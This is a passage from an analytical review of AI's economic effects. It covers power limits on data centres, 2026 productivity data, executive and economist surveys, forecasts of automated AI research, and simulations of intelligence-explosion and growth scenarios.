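Electricity supply could slow the boom even if funding did not. AI chips already use tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so each watt supported about a third more computing every year.

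At that rate of improvement, chip capacity growing 2.5-fold a year needs almost 1.9 times as much electricity each year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI would use about 370 gigawatts after four years, roughly a tenth of the electricity the world now generates. Even at the pace of China's record expansion, a country would need more than five years to double its electricity supply. Individual regions would run short much sooner, because a finished data centre can't run until the grid can supply it or its owner builds a power station on site.

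The first signs of a power limit would be chips waiting in storage and delayed or cancelled data centres. But cancellations alone would not show that power was the limit, since companies also cancel projects when money is short or when they find a better site.

### What has reached output so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 8 December that productivity outside farming, measured as output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Hours worked did not change, so all of the growth in output came from higher productivity.

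However, quarterly figures are very noisy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported in November that the first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%. The rise over the whole year was also smaller, at 2.4%. The first estimate of that rise, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1%.

Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. That period includes three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the latest year, and there is no sign yet that machines are greatly speeding up the production of other machines.

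Companies report little effect from AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is close to Cowen's guess for AI's effect on annual growth.

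According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the survey took place between November 2025 and January 2026. It covered a period when AI could do much less than it can now, so a new survey would probably find larger effects. But Baslandze and colleagues' survey, published in May 2026, still found a productivity paradox, in which AI's apparent benefits were not showing up in the figures. They think this is most likely because the resulting revenue takes time to arrive.

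### Why the investment is so much larger than the effect

The gap exists partly because even a very successful $730 billion investment in new equipment would be hard to detect in national statistics at first. If the equipment earned a generous 20% a year, it would add $146 billion to annual output, about half a per cent of the US economy. Most of the equipment bought in 2026 has been running for months at most, and its users are spread around the world. The latest revision alone changed the estimate of annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points.

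Slow adoption probably explains much of the rest. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if they got twice as much done in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. If this explanation is right, hours of use should rise, and productivity should improve first at the companies that have changed how they work. The improvement should then spread over several years, even without another breakthrough in AI.

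Poor measurement is a weaker explanation. Official statistics may miss improvements in quality, or free services that replace paid ones, so AI could be helping people more than the figures show. Executives' reports are harder to explain this way, because executives know their own companies. Benefits that nobody pays for would also do little for the investment loop, because they bring in no revenue to spend on chips. If measurement is the main problem, customers' spending on AI should keep rising while official productivity barely changes.

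The remaining possibility is that the loop is weak and AI earns too little to pay for the equipment. If chips and buildings last five years on average, the $730 billion has to bring in at least $146 billion a year beyond running costs to recover the investment. The first signs of a weak loop would be unused data centres and falling prices for computing power. Lenders and shareholders would then refuse to fund more. Sevilla's evidence of unmet demand suggests this isn't happening for now, but customers may want much less once AI companies have to charge enough to cover the full cost.

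Slow adoption can also make the investment loop fail. Factory owners could take four decades to make good use of electricity because their motors and buildings lasted a long time. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a ten-year delay in revenue would be too long for the companies now borrowing to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues left the investment loop out of their September calculation partly because they expected loops through the wider economy to be slower. Over the next two or three years, AI revenue will therefore be a more useful sign of the loop's strength than national productivity, especially if revenue starts to grow faster than spending on chips.

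## Forecasts and surveys of experts

Revenue and productivity figures cover only what AI has already done, so a date for automated research or a growth rate for the 2030s has to come from a forecast. Some forecasters state a personal probability after reading the evidence, some organisations survey groups of people, and some researchers run simulations under many different assumptions. The results are hard to compare because they are rarely answers to the same question.

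### Personal judgements

In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used public information to estimate about a 60% chance that a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. He argues that most AI research is engineering, which AI already does well. In the test closest to what he forecasts, AI agents tried to improve small language models by training them further. The best agents scored 25–28%, while versions trained by human researchers scored 51%.

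Clark gave a lower estimate for 2027 because AI had not yet shown much creativity. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis five months later weakens that reason, although solving a famous problem is different from deciding which AI experiments are worth running. If his forecast proves wrong, he expects the cause to be a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the same date at slightly less than 30%, up from about 15%. Part of the gap between this forecast and Clark's may come from different definitions. A model that trained its successor more slowly and at greater cost than human staff would fulfil Clark's forecast without speeding up progress.

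### Surveys about the pace of AI progress

A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", to estimate the growth of effective compute. Superforecasters have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute is four times as large.

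The experts gave a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold before 2029. This would mean that effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before then as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

When the respondents then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement. But the experts' median hardly moved, which is odd if they considered the result important evidence. There were also only eight experts, so one or two answers could shift their median considerably.

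The two groups disagreed much more about physical consequences. The survey included four extreme events, among them world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration in AI did not close the gap, partly because superforecasters expected physical barriers. Energy use could double in a year only if people or robots built power stations and the equipment to use their output extremely quickly, so the disagreement is largely about the machine replication loop.

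Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### Simulations of AI progress

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what would happen after AI had taken over AI research, with the number of chips held fixed. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The main inputs are the initial jump in speed, the return to research, and how far software can improve.

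A rough calculation shows how much these inputs matter. If computing power normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold in a normal year. To match three normal years of progress through software alone, algorithms would have to become about 1,700 times as efficient. To match ten years, they would have to become about 60 billion times as efficient.

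If the doubling time stayed at one month, the faster end of Forethought's guess, a year would bring 12 doublings, or slightly more than three normal years of progress. At two months, the slower end, a year would bring less than two normal years of progress. Ten normal years of progress would take 36 doublings. Starting from a one-month doubling time, these would fit into a year if each doubling took 8% less time than the last. That requires a return to research of only about 1.14, well within the range of current estimates.

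The limit hardly matters for three years of progress, but ten years of progress would use up 36 of the 40 doublings available if, as Forethought estimates, there is room for a trillionfold improvement. The simulation's range for this limit came from interviews about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. In a reply to readers, a co-author accepted that the range should be much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

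These results assume full automation, which partly explains why they are so much higher than METR's. Multiplying the 60% by Redwood Research's estimate of just under 30% for full automation gives about 18%, close to the METR experts' 20%. Using Clark's estimate instead gives 36%. The match between 18% and 20% is partly luck, because METR's question requires two years of fast progress, all of it before 2029.

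Simulated dates can also change a lot without any new evidence about AI. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a substantial chance that AI would surpass the best human programmers by 2027. This forecast supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. By December 2025, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the team's median date for fully automated coding had moved by roughly three to five years, mainly because the team had improved its model.

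The revised model is still sensitive to single inputs. In an example from its developer, the AI Futures Project, increasing the present doubling time for the length of tasks AI can handle from 4 to 4.5 months moves the forecast date for automated coding from June to October 2028. Requiring AI to handle much longer tasks before coding counts as automated moves it to December 2029.

### Simulations of economic growth

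Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole investment loop, with AI automating more tasks as effective compute grows. In the simulations, world economic growth rises from its usual 3% a year to roughly 6–60% while automation is under way, or 2 to 20 times the usual rate.

The model assumes that enough computing power and innovation will eventually automate any task, and that AI without a body can replace people in physical work. Epoch AI warns against treating the results as precise predictions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), acknowledges that the model leaves out data shortages and improvements in technology unrelated to AI.

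Potlogea and Ho tried to slow the simulated growth by adding uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the benefits of their research, and displaced workers who never find other work. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They were surprised by how little the bottlenecks between tasks mattered.

GATE's assumed elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.61, explains some of this. It is about twice the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. By the weak-link formula, making 30% of labour tasks free raises the combined output of all labour tasks by about 75% at GATE's elasticity, but by only 17% at Jones and Tonetti's. Potlogea and Ho report that even much stricter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration, but the early surge is much less certain than the growth that follows full automation.

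*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, compares three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI makes GDP 1.6% larger by 2030 in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year.

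That 15% comes from AI taking over office work very quickly. It does not depend on robots, which the model leaves out, or on automated research, which adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. The model stops in 2030, so it does not show whether growth would continue at that pace or fall once AI had taken over most office work.

### What economists expect

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.07% a year over a decade. Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years, at an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying these gives

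$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066,$$

or 0.66% over the decade.

The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the work that early language models seemed able to do. If AI took over ten times as much work at the same saving, the gain would be 6.6%. The method also leaves out feedback loops, since the savings do not pay for more AI and AI does not discover anything. Other economists have got larger results from similar reasoning. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Aghion and Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs of 1.5 points.

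Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey of economists so far, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth overall, and then on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth:

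| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the typical economist gave only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7%, even under rapid progress. The final sample contained 69 economists, only two of them from the group of especially well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results.

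Newer surveys are less specific about growth. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists published in October 2026. In it, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. "Significantly" could mean half a percentage point of growth a year or ten. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists in December expected ordinary growth to continue. They thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, so they saw a weak investment loop as a serious possibility.

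Economists have also signed a much more dramatic statement, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the total was approaching 2,000 within days. The statement is consistent with the survey, because a person can think such a transformation is unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it.

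### Why the growth forecasts differ

Growth forecasts depend heavily on how much work forecasters assume AI will take over. Acemoglu gets 0.07% by assuming it takes over less than a twentieth of all work. Korinek and colleagues get 15% in their extreme scenario, where AI takes over nearly half of cognitive work. Binder gets doubling times of a year or two by assuming that machines do all work. In the simulation where output becomes infinite within six years, AI does all software research and a little of all other work.

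Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in their survey remained when respondents assumed the same AI progress, so they disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. This finding conflicts with Cunningham's argument that disagreement about AI's future abilities explains most of the differences between forecasts.

Part of the explanation is that their rapid scenario describes what AI can do, while Korinek and colleagues specify how much work it does. An economist can accept that robots will be able to work in any factory by 2030 and still expect regulation and slow adoption to keep them out of most factories for years. The rapid scenario also covers most tasks, not all, so the remaining tasks could be weak links that slow growth. Even so, growth of 3.5% almost two decades after such machines arrive seems low. It would require companies to leave cheap,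 capable machines largely unused for a long time, or a few remaining tasks to hold back nearly everything else.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are among the economists who expect an explosion in AI's abilities but not in output. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.7%, the economy would double in 15 years.

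They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on whatever is automated, enough buyers and investment, no hugely destructive cyberattacks, and very rapid technological progress from automated research. The first three would be hard to achieve. The fifth isn't strictly necessary, because Binder's first estimates show double-digit growth without any new technology.

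### Shared evidence

Many of the forecasts use the same data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Clark, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project all rely on METR's measurements of task length. Clark also cites Anthropic's test of how much faster AI can make training code run. If either measurement exaggerates progress, several forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

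The researchers overlap as well. Philip Trammell co-wrote the review of growth theory, the survey of economists and the September calculation of the research loop's strength. Anton Korinek co-wrote the same review, the innovation-network model and the three scenarios. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but it means the forecasts are not independent tests of the theories. They are more useful for showing where informed people disagree, especially when respondents answer the same question under several assumptions.

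### Forecasts that have come due

The clearest miss so far is in GATE, which put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Analysts put the five big technology companies' AI spending in 2026 at about $730 billion, less than a thirtieth of that. The model's planner invests for everyone's benefit and knows that automation will succeed, so Potlogea and Ho never expected investors to spend as much. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but say they cannot fully explain the gap. Investors might also have good reasons for caution that the model omits, so its timing deserves little trust.

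Acemoglu's ten-year forecast still has eight years to run. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI's effect on productivity still appeared small in mid-2026, and attributed the recent improvement mostly to causes that predate generative AI. But two years at Acemoglu's rate would add only 0.14% to productivity, less than the typical revision to a single year's figures, so this finding cannot distinguish his estimate from one several times as large.

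The deadline has passed for OpenAI's goal of an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026", which Clark quotes, but the goal is too vague to tell whether OpenAI met it. METR's question is more precise. Any qualifying two-year period must begin by January 2027, so a threefold acceleration would have to start almost immediately or already be under way. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled makes this more plausible than it looked in 2025, but the finding covers only one company and is based on test scores instead of effective compute.

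Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. It also cites one interpretation of the odds as four to one against such growth. At those odds, betting on 15% growth pays off on average only if its chance is above 20%. Growth that met the bet's threshold would show that explosive growth had begun, but its absence through 2033 would be little evidence about later years.
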